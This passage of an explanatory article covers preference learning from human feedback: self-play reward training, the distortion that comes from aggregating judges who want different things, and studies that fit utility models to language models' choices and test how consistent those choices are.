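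The developer doesn't have such a good opponent at the start, so the algorithm builds one in stages. In each stage, the chatbot trains against a fixed opponent, and the improved chatbot becomes the next opponent. Each stage adds at least a constant amount of reward while the opponent is still poor, so about R_max stages are enough. This resembles measuring a large payoff gap through intermediate options, but the aim is a good chatbot rather than an accurate score for every response.

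The number of judgements is then proportional to R_max⁷/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward. This is polynomial but can still be large. If R_max is 10, the seventh power is ten million, while exp(R_max) is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the exponential stays smaller until R_max reaches about 21.5, where the odds between the best and worst responses are about two billion to one.

In experiments where a program stood in for the human judges, the method had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two older methods. A separate test supports the explanation more directly. Between the second and third rounds of training, the win rate rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses in every pair came from the latest version of the chatbot, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the original version.

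### When the judges want different things

The judges may also disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. They also observe that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's judgements ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This count mixes how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it.

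Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower users' average payoff. In their model, users are quantal responders with the same λ, but their payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, can differ. The "distortion" of a training method is the worst-case ratio, given unlimited data, of the highest possible average payoff to the average payoff the method achieves.

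If users never err, their choices contain no information about how strongly they feel, and the distortion of any voting rule can grow without limit as the number of options rises. With noise, the best possible distortion depends only on λ:

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This holds for any method if each user makes one comparison. To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose response A is worth 1 to 3.7% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other response is worth 0.01 to the majority and nothing to the minority. If λ is 7.6, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority rejects it only 52% of the time. Every response, including A, therefore wins half its comparisons, so the developer can't tell that A's average payoff is 3.8 times as high as any other's.

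The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens at large payoff gaps. A payoff gap of 1 is a hundred times as large as a gap of 0.01, but it moves the choice probability only 26 times as far from one half. With heavier noise, the curve is closer to a straight line over the whole range of payoffs, so win rates measure average payoffs more closely.

| λ | Best possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
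|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 7.6 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 64 |

Noisier users allow a better guarantee if there are enough of them. With limited data, the error term in the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/λ as the noise increases.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. This method achieves the best possible distortion, even when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour. RLHF and DPO do not have this guarantee under that constraint.

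Suppose λ is 7.6, and 99.8% of users have payoffs of 0.13 for response A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The others have a payoff of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. A's average payoff is about 65 times B's, but B wins 0.25% of its comparisons with C, because of the minority, while A wins 0.23%. If C appears in comparisons 10,000 times as often as A or B, the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C, and scores B higher. This is harmless if the chatbot can give C. But if the original chatbot almost never gave C, training may only be able to shift the chatbot between A and B, and RLHF shifts it to B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with λ in such cases, and that the distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

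Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign of hidden context, and the developer can then avoid responses that some people may strongly dislike. This method can't identify response A in the first example, where every comparison comes out even. To identify it, the developer would need several judgements from the same person.

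### Language models as the agents

Researchers also use these formulas to infer what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They made 23 models choose between pairs of them, usually asking each question ten times and presenting the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a Gaussian payoff with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

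P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. To save questions, they concentrated on pairs whose estimated means were close.

The fitted payoffs predicted other choices more accurately when the model was more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also used them to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A researcher could find an exchange rate without noise by varying the number of lives until a perfectly consistent model switched its choice, as in the standard gamble.

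One criticism is that forced choices can create preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked the countries when it could not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models a neutral option when asking for their stated preferences, and they chose it between 48% and 100% of the time. A model could answer neutrally because the payoff gap is small or because its developers trained it to, so neutral answers don't settle whether forced choices reflect real preferences.

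Some models also tend to pick whichever option has a particular label. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders, but it always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and show that averaging over both orders makes the payoffs fit better. But this kind of inconsistency is poor for measuring payoff gaps. A model that followed such a rule exactly would seem to choose its preferred option 50% of the time for every gap below some threshold and 100% of the time above it, so its choice frequencies would not show how large a gap was.

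Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions for each model. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, and the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. For at least three of the four, the averaged ranking didn't match the model's answers to any single set of questions.

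Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the inconsistencies of seven open-weight models could be noise around one set of payoffs. An agent passes their test if its errors depend only on payoff gaps. People's choices between rectangles and between lotteries had failed the same test. Nearly all the models failed it on nearly all the tasks, even with the wording and order held fixed. Failing this test doesn't rule out the model of Mazeika and colleagues, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles, which no set of independent Gaussian payoffs can produce. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

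A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, as if different judges were answering. A learner that treated the mixture as one noisy agent would mistake disagreement between the rankings for small differences in payoff, just as it would with a group of people who disagreed.

Asking for numbers directly does not avoid the problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had LLMs estimate how much a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make that person indifferent to swapping one for the other. The payment should equal the difference between the first two estimates, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

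Payoffs that predict one kind of choice may also fail to predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, and the fitted payoffs correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used for fitting. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for the higher-payoff outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time, so they were able to improve their work.

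### Capability, consistency and precision

Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models choose more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a model's choices among three randomly picked outcomes formed a cycle. An agent that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for a large Llama model and OpenAI's frontier models.

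Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out or at least begin the tasks they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and choice probabilities further from 50% (a correlation of 0.51). But weaker models often favour the option in one position. Without the most biased models, the correlation for cycles was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for occupational tasks, and the correlation for occupational tasks could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue for including these models because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. The cause matters to a learner, though, because losing position bias doesn't remove any information about payoffs.

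If a rise in λ makes a model's choices more consistent, the model will rarely err when the payoff gap is large, so large gaps become harder to measure from choice frequencies. As with people, the researcher can instead compare outcomes that are closer in value, or adjust the stakes until the model switches its choice.

With language models, unlike with people, researchers can often read the probability of each answer directly, as Wasson and colleagues did, instead of waiting for rare errors. They can also change the noise by adjusting the temperature, a setting that divides the log-odds between two one-word answers and so works like 1/λ. Odds of 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become about 12 to 1 at a temperature of 4, which is close to the best level for measuring a gap. The resulting errors still depend on the model's original probabilities, unlike errors that a learner adds to a finished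 record.

The researcher then has to assume that those probabilities follow the model's payoffs. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They add that they read the probabilities before the models reasoned, and that reasoning can change a model's answer.
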